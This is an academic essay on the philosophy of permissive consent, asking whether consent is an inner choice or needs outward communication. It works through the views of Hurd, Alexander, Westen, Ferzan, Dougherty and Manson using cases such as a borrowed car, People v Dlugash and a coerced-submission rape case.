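# Consent as a State of Mind, and the Problem of Secret Consent

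## What consent changes, and the dispute over what it is

A person consents when she allows someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong her. Consent separates borrowing from theft and sex from rape, and doctors need it before they operate. A contractor can also consent to the terms of a contract, which gives him new duties, and political philosophers sometimes speak of citizens consenting to the authority of a state. The kind at issue here is what philosophers call permissive consent, which Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, defines by its effect of releasing people from duties.

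There is broad agreement about what consent changes, but people dispute what a person has to do to give it, and in particular whether she can give it in her mind without expressing it.

### Lending a car

Suppose Paul has a flight to catch and asks his neighbour Ruth for her car. Before she answers, Paul has a duty to Ruth not to drive it away, and she has a corresponding claim-right against him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines a claim in terms of such a duty. One person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to her to do it. The "something" can be an omission, such as leaving the car alone, and everyone else in the street has the same duty to Ruth.

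When Ruth says yes, Paul's duty lapses for as long as the loan lasts, and everyone else's stays the same. The ability to change rights and duties by choosing to is called a normative power, an idea that goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). Promising is another normative power, but it creates a duty rather than removing one. Ruth has other powers over her car too. She could sell it, which would transfer her claim to the buyer, or abandon it, which would end her claim. By lending it, she waives her claim only against one person and for one purpose.

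People have reason to want such a power. Without it, as Renzo (2022) points out in *Defective Normative Powers*, a surgeon would wrong every patient he touched, and a neighbour who came in to water the plants would be trespassing. Others might refuse to help on those terms, and if they did help, they would wrong the person they were helping.

A more exact statement of what consent does comes from Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*. When X gives valid consent to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty that Y owed to X not to do it, a duty that rests on X's claim-right. Other things being equal, Y can then act without wronging X, and X loses the special standing she would have had to complain. Healey words this narrowly on purpose. A common formula has it that consent makes a wrong act right, and his examples show that this claims too much:

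- Two surgeons consent to sex with each other at an hour when both should be in the operating theatre saving a patient's life. Neither wrongs the other, but both wrong the patient.
- The owner of a great painting allows someone to destroy it. The person who does so may still breach a general duty to respect great art, a duty he owes to nobody in particular.
- A patient agrees to either of two operations. The surgeon still owes her the one he reasonably believes to be better for her, so he can wrong her by choosing the other, even though she consented to both.

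The same could be true of Ruth's loan. If Paul's trip is trivial and her family will be stuck without a car for days, it may be wrong of him, all things considered, to accept her offer, even though he violates no right of hers by driving off.

An act can also be justified without consent. In *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, Keiser (2022) imagines someone who takes a car without the owner's consent to drive a sick child to hospital. The emergency justifies taking the car, but taking it may still wrong the owner. So whether Paul wrongs Ruth and whether he ought to take the car are separate questions, and consent bears directly only on the first. Wronging a person is also different from harming her. As the legal theorist Kimberly Kessler Ferzan observes, a boxer who agrees to a fight and goes home with a bloody nose has been harmed, but his opponent did not violate his rights by landing the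 punch. Ferzan's article, *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape* (2016), is one of the main defences of the idea that consent happens in the mind.

Consent works only if it is valid, which means that the person giving it is suitably informed, competent to decide and free from duress. If Ruth says yes because Paul threatened her, her yes does not release him from any duty. Much work in medical ethics since the 1970s has addressed how much a person must understand and how free she must be, as Nir Eyal recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Every case below assumes that these conditions hold, so the only remaining question is what giving consent consists in.

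### Wronging someone and being to blame for it

Ferzan uses two cases to distinguish violating someone's rights from being blameworthy, which people often conflate. In the first, a driver accidentally runs someone over through no fault of his own. He has violated the victim's right, but nobody should blame him. In the second, a man shoots at someone he means to kill, but the target is already dead. He has not killed anyone, yet he is as blameworthy as if he had.

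New York's highest court decided a real version of the second case. During a quarrel over rent in Brooklyn in 1973, Joe Bush shot Michael Geller with a .38 pistol. Two to five minutes later, their companion, Melvin Dlugash, fired about five shots from a .25 into Geller's head. None of the medical experts could say with certainty whether Geller was still alive by then. In *People v Dlugash*, Jasen (1977) held for the court that the prosecution had not proved murder, because shooting a dead body is not murder. The court could still hold Dlugash for attempted murder, since the jury had enough evidence to conclude that he believed Geller was alive. His belief was decisive because, under the New York statute, impossibility is no defence if the crime would have been possible on the facts as the defendant believed them to be.

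To wrong someone is to violate her claim-right, whatever one believed at the time. Culpability is blameworthiness, and it depends on what the actor intended, believed, or should have concluded from the evidence he had. Either can occur without the other. If Ruth's brother tells Paul, falsely but convincingly, that she has agreed to lend him her car, and Paul takes it, he wrongs Ruth but is not to blame. If Paul instead sets out to steal Ruth's car but in the dark drives off in his own, which is the same model, he violates no right of hers over the car, but he is culpable because he intended to steal it.

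On most accounts, as Bolinger notes in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, an innocent mistake affects only whether the actor deserves blame or punishment. It does not reduce the wrong, and he still owes any compensation the wrong calls for. Criminal liability, however, depends mostly on culpability, which is why the blameless driver goes free while the man who shot at a corpse may be punished.

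The word "permissible" tends to blur all this. One can say that it was not permissible for Paul to take the car on the brother's word, because Ruth had not agreed, or that it was, because he had every reason to think she had. The same disagreement occurs throughout moral philosophy. In an example from Graham's *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, Chen is about to flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All her evidence indicates that the switch will only turn on the light, but it will in fact set off a bomb and kill twenty people. Objectivists, as Graham calls them, hold that it would be wrong for Chen to flip the switch, though she would be blameless, while subjectivists hold that it would not be wrong.

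Derek Parfit's remedy was to distinguish several senses of "wrong". *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains them for general readers. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong if the world were as the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe. The dispute over this approach is still open. Graham thinks dividing the word this way misses the point, because a conscientious person who wonders what it would be wrong to do is asking one question and wants one answer.

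The word "permissible" can cause confusion in discussions of consent. Ferzan ties permissibility to the nature of the act, and she reads Alan Wertheimer, another prominent writer on sexual consent, as tying it to the actor's blame. Two writers who differed in this way could agree about everything a man did and knew and still disagree about whether he acted "permissibly". From here on, the word is therefore used with its sense stated, either that the act violates no right of the person affected, given the facts, or that the actor's evidence justifies it.

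### An inner choice, an outward act, or both

What must Ruth do, then, to release Paul from his duty? Philosophers have given three main answers.

- **An inner choice.** Ruth consents when she makes up her mind to allow it, and anything she says is only evidence that she has.
- **An outward act.** Ruth consents by saying yes, handing over the keys or doing something else that conveys permission, whatever is going on in her head.
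- **Both together.** Ruth consents when she has made the choice and has also expressed it.

The first answer is the mental-state view. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016) hold that consent is just an attitude, which can exist without anyone communicating it. Defenders of this view disagree about which attitude it is. In *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, Dougherty (2019) groups the other two answers as versions of the behavioural view, since both make some outward behaviour necessary. Keiser argues that inner states and outward behaviour can each change what is permitted, depending on the context.

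Defenders of the mental-state view agree that Ruth should tell Paul her decision if she wants him to catch his flight, since he cannot read her mind. As Renzo explains it, the disagreement is over when Paul's duty ends. On the mental-state view, it ends when Ruth decides, and her "yes" informs Paul that it has ended. On the behavioural view, it ends only once she has communicated her decision or, on some versions, at least tried to.

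Usually this makes no practical difference. If Ruth decides to lend the car and says so, she has consented on all three answers, and if she does neither, she has consented on none. The answers conflict when she does only one. Suppose she says "of course, take it" out of politeness, having privately decided not to allow it. She has consented only if an outward act is enough. If she has instead decided to allow it but says nothing, she has consented only if an inner choice is enough.

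This last possibility is secret consent, the test case for the mental-state view. Someone who consents secretly has decided to consent but has conveyed nothing, by silence or otherwise. By contrast, when a patient sees a nurse coming with a syringe and does not protest, Eyal counts her silence as a behavioural expression of consent, because that is what it conveys by convention. Doctors treat an unconscious patient in an emergency on the presumption that she would agree if she were able to, but she has made no choice. Nor has a neighbour who would happily say yes if Paul asked but has never thought about it.

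Suppose Ruth sees Paul get into her car without having asked. She thinks "that's fine, let him", but Paul never learns of it. How much blame he deserves depends on whether he has good grounds for thinking she wouldn't mind or doesn't care whether she does. The dispute is over whether he has wronged her.

The literature has many such cases. In Ferzan's, a neighbour cuts across her lawn to reach the street, and she thinks "that is okay with me" without ever telling him. Dougherty, who rejects the mental-state view, gives a case with higher stakes, designed to be fair to his opponents. Sid and Sara are inexperienced and shy. Each intends to have sex if the other does too, and to give up any moral complaint about it, but both are too nervous to try to say so. Sid correctly believes that Sara is willing, because he assumes she would refuse outright if she were not, and they have sex. Dougherty's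 view commits him to calling the sex non-consensual, whereas Ferzan holds that the neighbour does her no wrong.

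## Consent as an inner choice: Hurd, Alexander, Westen and Ferzan

If the neighbour who cuts across Ferzan's lawn does her no wrong, then her thought "that is okay with me" removed his duty to keep off, although he never learned of it. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) points out that people who promise or consent create and remove duties merely by deciding to. She calls this moral magic, and thinks it happens all the time and ought to seem stranger than it does. Later defenders and critics of the mental-state view mostly start from her article and Larry Alexander's reply, published the same year.

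### The argument from autonomy

Hurd traces the power to consent to autonomy, which she understands as a capacity to make laws for oneself. An autonomous person can create and remove rights and duties, and respecting her as autonomous means accepting that her decisions have this effect. From there Hurd argues in three steps:

1. Consent matters morally because a person who consents exercises her autonomy.
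2. People exercise autonomy by willing, and here by willing a change in their own rights and other people's duties.
3. So consent is an act of will.

Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book by the legal theorist Peter Westen, concludes that consent must take place in the mind because willing does. Alexander disagrees with Hurd about much else but accepts the link between consent and autonomy. Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, holds that someone who could not alter other people's obligations by consenting would not be fully autonomous.

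Hardly anyone in this debate denies that consent serves autonomy. Bolinger objects only that it also serves other purposes, such as letting people assure one another that a boundary has moved. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, which is ambiguous. It can mean that exercising autonomy requires willing something, which would make the inner choice necessary for consent, or that exercising autonomy consists only in willing, which would make the choice sufficient as well. The mental-state view requires both claims, but the second does not follow from the first. A voter, for example, exercises her autonomy at the polling station and can't do so without choosing, but she has not voted until she marks the ballot.

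Renzo finds much the same gap in Ferzan's version of the argument. Ferzan holds that the powers to consent, to promise and to abandon property all rest on autonomy. Yet she treats an unheard promise as a silent vow, which creates no duty to anyone else. If autonomy supports a power that people can exercise only out loud, it can't by itself show that they can consent in silence. Ferzan answers that consent resembles abandoning property more than promising, but whether it does is a separate question.

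There is a strong case that consent requires an inner choice, and many people who think consent must also be expressed accept this. Hurd gives examples of people who show the outward signs of consent without making the choice. Someone with Tourette's syndrome involuntarily blurts out "yes". An immigrant in a queue holds out her arm, expecting a stamp, and a doctor vaccinates her. The doctor may be blameless, but in Hurd's view he has an excuse for vaccinating her rather than her permission.

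Manson (2016), a critic of the mental-state view, imagines three versions of a case in *Permissive consent*. In the first, a woman nods and offers her hand when a man asks to kiss it. In the second, he has threatened to kill her if she refuses, and in the third, she mistakes him for her lover. She makes the same gesture each time but gives permission only in the first. Manson allows that one plausible explanation is that she never makes the right choice in her mind in the other two.

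Hurd says the inner choice is sufficient only for what she calls prima facie consent, meaning consent that counts unless something such as youth, insanity or duress defeats it. If nothing defeats it, a person needs to do nothing more than make up her mind.

### Whether the choice is enough on its own

Defenders argue that an inner choice is sufficient for consent largely by asking what communicating it adds. In Manson's account of their reasoning, a patient who tells her surgeon that she agrees to an operation gives him knowledge and protects him from blame. But she had already given up her objection when she decided, so telling him seems to contribute nothing else.

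Hurd considers another explanation of what saying "yes" contributes. It might be what the philosopher John Searle called a declaration, an utterance that brings about what it announces. When an umpire calls "you're out", for example, the player is out, whatever the umpire privately believes about the play. Hurd doubts that "yes" works this way, given the involuntary "yes" and the outstretched arm. Even if it did, she adds, saying "yes" could be one way of releasing someone from a duty without being the only way.

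Hurd's most difficult case for the other side is a person who cannot communicate by any means. According to Manson, she argues in the 1996 article that a severely disabled person in this position can still consent, even though nobody else can ever know it. In the 2005 review, she makes the point again about mute quadriplegics. If consent requires an outward act, they have also lost the power to make another person's touch permissible by welcoming it, which Hurd thinks would be a cruel thing to say.

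Many readers will draw the opposite lesson. As Manson observes, it would surely be wrong to attempt sexual contact with someone who could give no sign of wanting it. Defenders reply that this reaction is about blame. A person who goes ahead without any sign is acting on hope or indifference, and he deserves blame for that whether or not the other person was willing. The reply is consistent, but it will persuade only those who already think that a person can deserve blame here without wronging anyone. The example does show a drawback of requiring an outward act, since the requirement takes a moral power away from people who can't perform one.

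Renzo gives an example in which the silent person has his own reason to consent. A father watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car, and he has no way of speaking to his son. He doesn't want his son to become a thief, or to be the victim of the theft himself, so he decides to let him have the money. Renzo argues that if the power to consent is valuable because it gives people control over what others owe them, then the father should have that control here too. He concedes that some will say the father has forgiven his son rather than consented. He also thinks the son still wrongs his father in another way, because trying to take someone's money without asking is disrespectful.

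The idea of control is also a reason not to require that the other person receive the message. If receipt were required and an email giving permission went to a spam folder, whether the sender had consented would depend on the filter.

Kent Hurtig's *Consent and Normativity* gives a different argument against the same requirement. On Hurtig's reconstruction, those who hold that consent is a communicative act reason that consent changes the moral relations between two people, that those relations can change for the recipient only if he is aware of the consent, and that he becomes aware of it only if she communicates it. Hurtig rejects the claim about awareness, because moral relations often change without anyone noticing. Suppose that close friends owe each other special concern, and that one betrays the other so badly, and with so little remorse, that the friendship is over. The betrayed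 friend no longer owes the other that concern, even if he hasn't yet found out about the betrayal. A legislature can likewise give a citizen a legal right that he never hears about. Hurtig argues that when people discover a change of this kind, they learn of something that had already happened.

Hurtig's other argument is about when consent happens. He imagines two people who can communicate only by post. A woman writes to ask whether she can stay at a man's house in a fortnight. The man reads her letter on Monday and that evening posts a reply saying she is more than welcome. She reads it on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks it obvious that the man consented on Monday and the woman found out on Wednesday. But if consent has to reach the other person, the man didn't consent until Wednesday.

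That seems right about the letter, but it doesn't show that consent can be secret. The host wrote down his permission and sent it, so someone who holds that consent requires only an attempt to communicate can also say that he consented on Monday. The legislature acts in public, too, and the false friend did something to betray his friend. These examples count against the idea that the other person must know, but leave open whether the consenter must do anything outward. Another of Hurtig's cases, a research subject whose signed form goes missing before anyone reads it, has the same limit. Only his paralysed patient, alert but unable to speak, consents without any outward sign, and there Hurtig relies on the same reaction that Hurd does.

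Hurtig is also an unusual ally for the mental-state view, because he argues that consent never makes an impermissible act permissible. His examples therefore bear on when a person has consented, not on whether her consent releases anyone from a duty.

### Four accounts of the choice

If consent is an inner choice, that choice must have some definite content. Ruth's consent covers the car, for instance, but not the golf clubs in the boot. Hurd, Alexander, Westen and Ferzan each describe that content differently.

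Hurd bases her account of consent on criminal law, where most crimes have a mental element, the mens rea, as well as an outward act. She thinks that consent has a mental element that mirrors the offender's. To consent to what would otherwise be a trespass, a landowner must intend what the trespasser would have to be culpable about, namely that this person enter this land. Hurd calls this the first identity thesis, and it narrows what a person consents to. If a woman has sex with a man she takes to be Robert Redford, she has not consented to sex with the man who is actually there. He may still escape liability if he reasonably believed that she was consenting to sex with him.

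For Hurd, consenting means intending that the other person do the act. Alexander argues that this can't be right, for two reasons. The first is that people can't strictly intend what somebody else does. Ruth can hope that Paul will drive carefully, and she can ask him to, but how he drives is up to him. Hurd has some room to reply, since "intent" in criminal law covers a person's purposes as well as her own movements, and people do make it their purpose that others act in certain ways.

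Alexander's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose Ruth's cousin asks to stay with her. She would much rather he didn't, but she decides that he may, and tells him so. He later cancels, and she is delighted. If she had intended him to come, his cancelling would have frustrated her intention. Yet she certainly consented, and he would not have been trespassing if he had come. One could rescue Hurd's account by saying that Ruth intended only for her cousin to come if he wanted to. But that intention is hard to distinguish from a decision that he may come, which is close to what Alexander proposes.

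Alexander (2014), in *The Ontology of Consent*, defines consent as the mental state of waiving one's moral or legal objection to an act. This deals with the case of the cousin, because Ruth can give up her objection to his visit while hoping that he won't come. It also removes the puzzle about intending other people's acts, since the consenter intends only to forgo her own moral objection.

Another difference between the waiver and Hurd's intention is that the intention can be described without moral words. Hurd's landowner simply intends that this man walk onto this field. Alexander thinks consent couldn't exist without moral notions. Ferzan is uneasy about that, because people rarely think about their rights when they let someone do something. They just think "this is okay with me", and she calls that choice to allow the act willed acquiescence. Her worry is much weaker if a waiver doesn't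 have to be put in legal terms. A child who thinks "he can have a go on my bike" has dropped her objection without needing a theory of rights. Ferzan regards the difference as a detail to sort out later. Her main point is that some kind of choosing is sufficient if it is done freely and with enough knowledge.

Westen's account, in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases*, is the broadest. It counts a person as acquiescing if she chooses something because she desires it unconditionally, because she prefers it under the circumstances, or because she is indifferent enough to leave it to others. Ruth, the reluctant host, is hard to place because she neither desires her cousin's visit nor is indifferent to it. She prefers allowing the visit to refusing him, but she doesn't prefer the visit itself to his staying away. She therefore consents on this account only if her preference can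 be about allowing the visit.

Alexander pointed out a further difficulty with "acquiescence", which is that people can acquiesce in things they object to but know they can't stop. Suppose Ruth is abroad when she hears that Paul has driven off in her car without asking. She can't do anything about it from there, so she stops fuming and gets on with her trip. In one sense she has acquiesced, but she still means to confront him when she gets home, so she hasn't waived anything. Ferzan grants that Alexander has a point. Her wording avoids the problem if one gives more weight to "okay with me" than to "acquiescence".

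Westen makes the converse point. In a line from his book that Hurd quotes, he warns against assuming that what a person could not have prevented must also have been unwelcome. The father watching the security camera could not have stopped his son, but he could still consent by deciding to let him have the money.

| What the consenter does | Host relieved when the guest cancels | Intending another's act | Submitting to what one can't stop |
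|---|---|---|---|
| Hurd: intends that the other person act | No consent, unless she intends only that he come if he wants to | Open to Alexander's objection | No consent, since resignation is not intention |
| Alexander: waives her objection | Consent | No difficulty, since the objection is hers | No consent while she still objects |
| Westen: desires the act, prefers it on balance, or doesn't mind | Consent only if her preference is for allowing the visit | No difficulty, since people can want what others do | "Factual" consent if she prefers it to the alternatives, even under threat |
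| Ferzan: decides "this is okay with me" | Consent | No difficulty, since she chooses only to allow it | No consent if she merely gives in, though "acquiescence" suggests otherwise |

Alexander's waiver account handles the three cases best, as long as we read it as plainly as Ferzan would. On that reading, it differs little from Ferzan's own account.

### Submitting at knifepoint

Westen's willingness to find consent under threat led him to disagree with Hurd. Their disagreement began with a real crime. In September 1992 a stranger with a knife broke into a woman's apartment in Austin, Texas. She was afraid that he would stab her if she resisted and that he might infect her with HIV, so she told him she would submit if he put on a condom. He did so and raped her. A grand jury declined to indict him, and one participant said afterwards that several members had thought her bargain amounted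 to consent. Another grand jury later indicted him.

The case outraged many people. Westen suspects that the grand jurors were confused rather than callous, and he blames the word "consent", which has two meanings in law. A person gives factual consent when she actually chooses something, for whatever reason. She gives legal consent when she chooses it under conditions of knowledge, competence and freedom that the law considers good enough to give the other person a defence. Lawyers switch between the two meanings without noticing. Some jurisdictions say that an underage girl's consent "is no defense" to a charge of statutory rape, and others that she is "too young to consent". The legal effect is the same, but only the first wording allows that she consented. In the 1970s Canada's rape statute referred to consent "extorted by threats", a phrase that makes sense only if consent means factual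 consent. England's statute used the word to mean legal consent. On Westen's reading, the prosecutor in Austin asked the grand jurors whether there was legal consent, and they answered whether there was factual consent.

Westen therefore says that the woman in Austin gave factual consent, because she preferred to submit rather than be stabbed, and that she was nonetheless raped. Hurd agrees that she was raped but denies that she consented, because in her view coerced consent "is no consent at all". Alexander had used a similar phrase nine years earlier. Westen wants to distinguish a victim who fights until her attacker overpowers her from one who gives in to save her life. Hurd questions whether this difference matters. She says that people might once have thought less of a woman who valued her life above her virtue, but that nobody should now, and that neither woman gives her attacker any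 right to do what he does. Hurd would keep the word "consent" for choices that change what others are permitted to do, and call everything else acquiescence.

She admits that the dispute may be largely semantic, but it matters in practice because both Westen and Hurd want juries to stop repeating the mistake made in Austin. Westen hopes to prevent it by teaching people that "consent" has two meanings, while Hurd hopes to do so by giving up one of those meanings.

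The case also affects how one should understand the inner choice. If consent required only Westen's preference on balance, the woman in Austin would have released her attacker from his duty, which is absurd. Westen must therefore rely heavily on the further conditions of freedom and knowledge. On Alexander's account, she never made the inner choice, because a woman who submits at knifepoint has not given up her complaint. His account still needs conditions of freedom, since a threat might frighten someone into sincerely giving up her complaint.

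Hurd and Alexander disagree about which threats invalidate consent. Hurd's second identity thesis is that consent fails under exactly the conditions that would excuse a criminal, so a threat invalidates consent if it is serious enough to give an offender a defence of duress. She defends this on grounds of equality, because it holds victims and defendants responsible for their choices on the same terms. Alexander objects that excuses are for wrongdoing, and consenting is not wrong. Courts can weigh a threat against the gravity of the crime it led to, but consenting is not a crime, so there is nothing to weigh the threat against. He asks whether it should take a greater or a lesser threat to turn sex into rape than to turn a gift into extortion, and thinks Hurd's thesis gives no way to answer.

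It is therefore uncertain whether Westen belongs among the defenders of the mental-state view. Manson leaves him out, on the ground that Westen's factual consent does not by itself change anyone's duties. In *Some Common Confusions*, Westen cites Hurd and Alexander as parties to a dispute he considers misconceived, because he thinks each jurisdiction can reasonably define consent in its rape law as either an attitude or an expression. In 2016, however, he joined them both in the reply to Dougherty, where they maintain that consent is just the attitude. The positions are compatible if the first concerns how legislatures may define a crime and the second concerns what consent is.

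### Something a person does

Ferzan holds that consent is an act people perform in their heads, like adding two and two or deciding which ice cream to buy. Opponents of the mental-state view sometimes say that consent is something people do, not something they think or feel, and she considers this an unfair way to put the question because mental acts are also things people do. Alexander calls consent a mental state, but Manson reads him as meaning an act too, rather than a condition that might just happen to someone.

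The argument from autonomy depends on this. The power to consent is discretionary. Ruth can use it generously or on a whim, for Paul and not for his brother, or not at all. She can't choose her moods in the same way. If a good mood were enough to release Paul from his duty, the weather or a pleasant lunch could determine who was allowed to drive her car, and her autonomy would have nothing to do with it. For the same reason, it isn't enough that she would have said yes if Paul had asked her.

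Wanting an act is also not the same as consenting to it. The reluctant host shows that people can consent to what they don't want, and Ferzan insists that this is true of sex too, where one partner may be enthusiastic and the other merely accommodating. She distinguishes consent from a request, which expresses a positive desire for the act. Letting a neighbour cross the lawn is consent, whereas inviting him to the house is a request.

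People can also want what they have not consented to. A recovering addict in hospital may crave the morphine a nurse is preparing but have firmly decided not to take it. If she injects him anyway, she violates his right even though she gives him what he wants. In a sentence Westen quotes, Hurd equates consent not to desire but to "the execution of a desire, namely, to choice".

Westen describes consent differently in his book and his article. In the passage of the book that Hurd quotes, a person need only "possess an unconditional desire" for something, so the addict's craving could count as factual consent. In the article, a person consents when she chooses what she desires, so the addict, who has chosen to go without, does not consent.

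## The case that consent must be made public

Smith notes in *Does morally valid consent require communication?* (2024) that most people who think consent requires an outward act, including Dougherty, also require an inner choice behind it. They deny only that the inner choice is enough by itself.

Those who think consent must be made public disagree about how public it has to be. In *On Wrongs and Crimes*, Dougherty (2018) sets out the options, which he takes from a book by the legal philosopher Victor Tadros. Suppose Ruth emails Paul to say that he can have her car.

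- On the uptake view, she has consented only if Paul realises that she is giving him permission.
- On the public-evidence view, she must express her permission in a way that gives Paul sufficient evidence of it, whether or not he draws the right conclusion.
- On the attempted-communication view, which Tadros favours, she need only try to tell him.
- On the mental-state view, she had already consented before she touched the keyboard.

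Tadros accepts that someone who believed she was telepathic could consent by trying to transmit a thought. Dougherty therefore classifies the attempted-communication view as a sophisticated mental view. For anyone without such beliefs, though, trying to communicate means behaving in some outward way. Dougherty himself thinks consent always requires some public behaviour, and that this behaviour must amount to communication when the stakes are high.

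### The mirror image of a promise

Dougherty's main argument, from his 2015 article *Yes Means Yes*, compares consenting to promising, since both change what one person owes another. Suppose Paula and Tim agree that he can use her car while she is away and that he will water her plants. Tim has to tell Paula he will water them, since a promise made only in his head gives her no claim on him. Dougherty thinks it would be odd if Paula could complete her half of the bargain silently. He also imagines Paula writing a letter in which she allows Tim to stay in her house and promises to stock the fridge. He thinks it would be just as odd if the permission took effect before she started writing, but the promise only once she communicated it.

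Dougherty explains why promises need communicating by looking at what they are for. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why Communication is Needed for Consent* (2016), a blog post that reconstructs his reasoning, gives the example of a neighbour who promises to look after a cat. The owner can rely on the promise and go on holiday, she has some control over what the neighbour does that week, and if all goes well they trust each other more afterwards. This works only if both of them know about the promise and each knows that the other knows, a condition philosophers call common knowledge. Consent has comparable purposes. It makes intimacy possible, lets other people alter one's body or property, and lets people share what they have. Dougherty argues that these purposes also depend on common knowledge, and that communication is the only reliable way to produce it.

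Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a reliable way of producing common knowledge may not be the only way. A neighbour who has looked after a cat for years might share an understanding with its owner that neither has put into words. But that doesn't help someone who consents secretly, because she and the other person have no shared understanding.

In their 2016 reply, Alexander and colleagues hold that Dougherty is right about promises but wrong about consent. An obvious reason to treat the two differently is that a promise creates a duty for the person who makes it, while consent removes somebody else's duty. A promise also gives the other person something to rely on, but he can't rely on it until he hears it. Renzo observes that many philosophers also believe a promise binds only once the promisee accepts it, whereas consent needs no acceptance. Heir (2025) adds in *Promises and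 Consent* that people can't readily revoke their promises, but consent to sex counts only if the person consents when the sex takes place, so even a sincere promise to have sex does not authorise it later.

Dougherty has a good answer to the point about whose duty changes. When Paula releases Tim from his promise to water the plants, she removes a duty of his, just as she does when she consents. If releasing him from the promise requires telling him, why wouldn't releasing him from his duty to leave her car alone require it too? Renzo replies that the two kinds of duty may end in different ways. A defender of the mental-state view could also deny that Paula has to tell Tim about the plants. If she decides on Monday that she no longer cares whether they live, and Tim forgets to water them on Tuesday, it is hard to see what complaint she has. However, people who find this plausible are probably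 already sympathetic to the mental-state view.

Renzo thinks the strategy is circular. Anyone who models consent on promising has already assumed that it needs communication, and Alexander and Ferzan make the opposite assumption when they model it on abandoning property. The argument about what consent is for is less vulnerable to this criticism because it depends less on the analogy. A permission that Tim has never heard of won't help him plan his week. But a permission can exist without being useful, like the legal right in Hurtig's example.

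### Aiming at someone else's recognition

In *Permissive consent*, Manson compares consent with giving orders, using the philosopher David Enoch's distinction between two ways of giving someone a reason. Suppose two people are walking under an umbrella and one remarks that the rain has stopped. The remark gives the one holding the umbrella a reason to take it down, but only by triggering a reason she already had, and it would have done the same for a stranger who overheard it. A colonel who orders his troops to attack intends to put them under a duty, and he intends the duty to arise through their recognising that intention. Enoch calls this robust reason-giving.

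Giving an order requires both intention and authority. A colonel who accidentally presses "send" on a draft order has not given an order, although the troops who act on it are not to blame. If a dictator's son who holds no rank shouts the same command, the soldiers may obey because they fear his father, but he is only exploiting a reason they already have.

Manson argues that consent changes reasons robustly, by removing them rather than giving them. Applied to Ruth and Paul, his account has four conditions:

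1. Ruth intends to change Paul's reasons, by setting aside his reason not to drive her car.
2. She intends Paul to recognise that intention.
3. She intends the change to depend, in an appropriate way, on his recognising it.
4. She does something that aims to fulfil these intentions.

Ruth can form the intentions in her head, but she has to act to carry them out, because she intends Paul to recognise something and her thoughts alone can't put him in a position to do so. Until she acts, she is like an officer who has decided to give an order but has not yet given it. The action can be almost anything, such as a nod, a wave or a code phrase they have agreed on. Ruth therefore gives her consent by saying "yes", rather than reporting consent she has already given in her mind.

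The comparison with orders gives Manson a strong answer to the objection that consent only takes a duty away. A colonel who shouts "cease the attack" also takes a duty away, and it would be strange if he had to address his troops to impose the duty but could cancel it in his head. If he privately decided to call off the attack, soldiers who had stayed in their trench out of cowardice would surely still have disobeyed him. This example is more persuasive than the case of Tim and the plants, but a defender of the mental-state view can say that orders exist to coordinate people, while consent also exists to give individuals control over their own rights.

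Manson does not require the other person to receive the message. Suppose the owner of a vintage motorbike leaves a friend a note telling her to feel free to take it for a spin, but the friend takes the bike without seeing the note. Manson says that the friend is to blame but does not wrong the owner, because the owner consented by leaving the note. His opponents also distinguish blame from wronging, but they will ask what the note achieved, since the friend knew no more than if the owner had only made up her mind. Manson has to answer that the note completed the act of consent, whether or not it informed anyone. That is consistent, but it is in tension with his third condition. The owner intended the change to depend on her friend's recognising what she was doing, yet it happened without that recognition.

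Someone who wanted to avoid this awkwardness could require uptake. Cases of slow post, like the host's letter in Hurtig's example, seem to count against this requirement, but Dougherty draws a reply from the philosopher Hallie Liberto's work on promises. Bertha posts a letter to Adam promising to be monogamous, and sleeps with her former boyfriend before it arrives. Liberto thinks promises require uptake, but that Bertha has still broken hers, because her duty can begin when she sends the letter, provided Adam eventually reads it. If Bertha had intercepted the letter, she would have broken no promise. Now suppose Sally emails Bill on Tuesday to say he can borrow her car on Wednesday, and he doesn't read the email until Thursday. On the same approach to consent, his reading it on Thursday makes it true that he was free to use the car on Wednesday.

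This lets the uptake view handle late messages but not lost ones, and it means that whether Bill wronged Sally on Wednesday depends on whether he checks his email on Thursday. The uptake view also gives people less control over whether they consent, as the email lost to a spam filter showed. Dougherty points out that people could still avoid consenting when they didn't want to, though they couldn't always succeed in consenting when they did. He suspects this would seldom matter in practice, because people can usually try again until the other person understands.

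Defenders of the mental-state view can answer Manson by distinguishing objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on what a person has grounds to believe. Paul's objective reason to leave the car alone disappears when Ruth makes up her mind, but his subjective reason remains until she tells him. Manson complains that this partly repeats the distinction between wronging and blame. He also replies that a private change of mind can affect what other people may do without being an exercise of any power. Suppose a remark would wrong a believer by insulting her religious convictions, and then she loses her faith without telling anyone. The remark would no longer wrong her, but she hasn't given anyone permission to make it. Manson thinks a silent decision about a motorbike could change other people's reasons only in this way.

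The comparison overlooks the important fact that Ruth decides about the car in order to change what Paul may do, whereas nobody loses her faith in order to change what others may say to her. Ruth's purpose makes her decision look like the exercise of a power, even though she doesn't address it to Paul. Manson's conditions exclude such a power because they make the other person's recognition part of what consent aims at. He can fairly ask his opponents why consent should lack a feature that promises and orders have. His opponents' best example is probably Renzo's father at the security camera, who has a reason to change his son's duties but no means of telling him.

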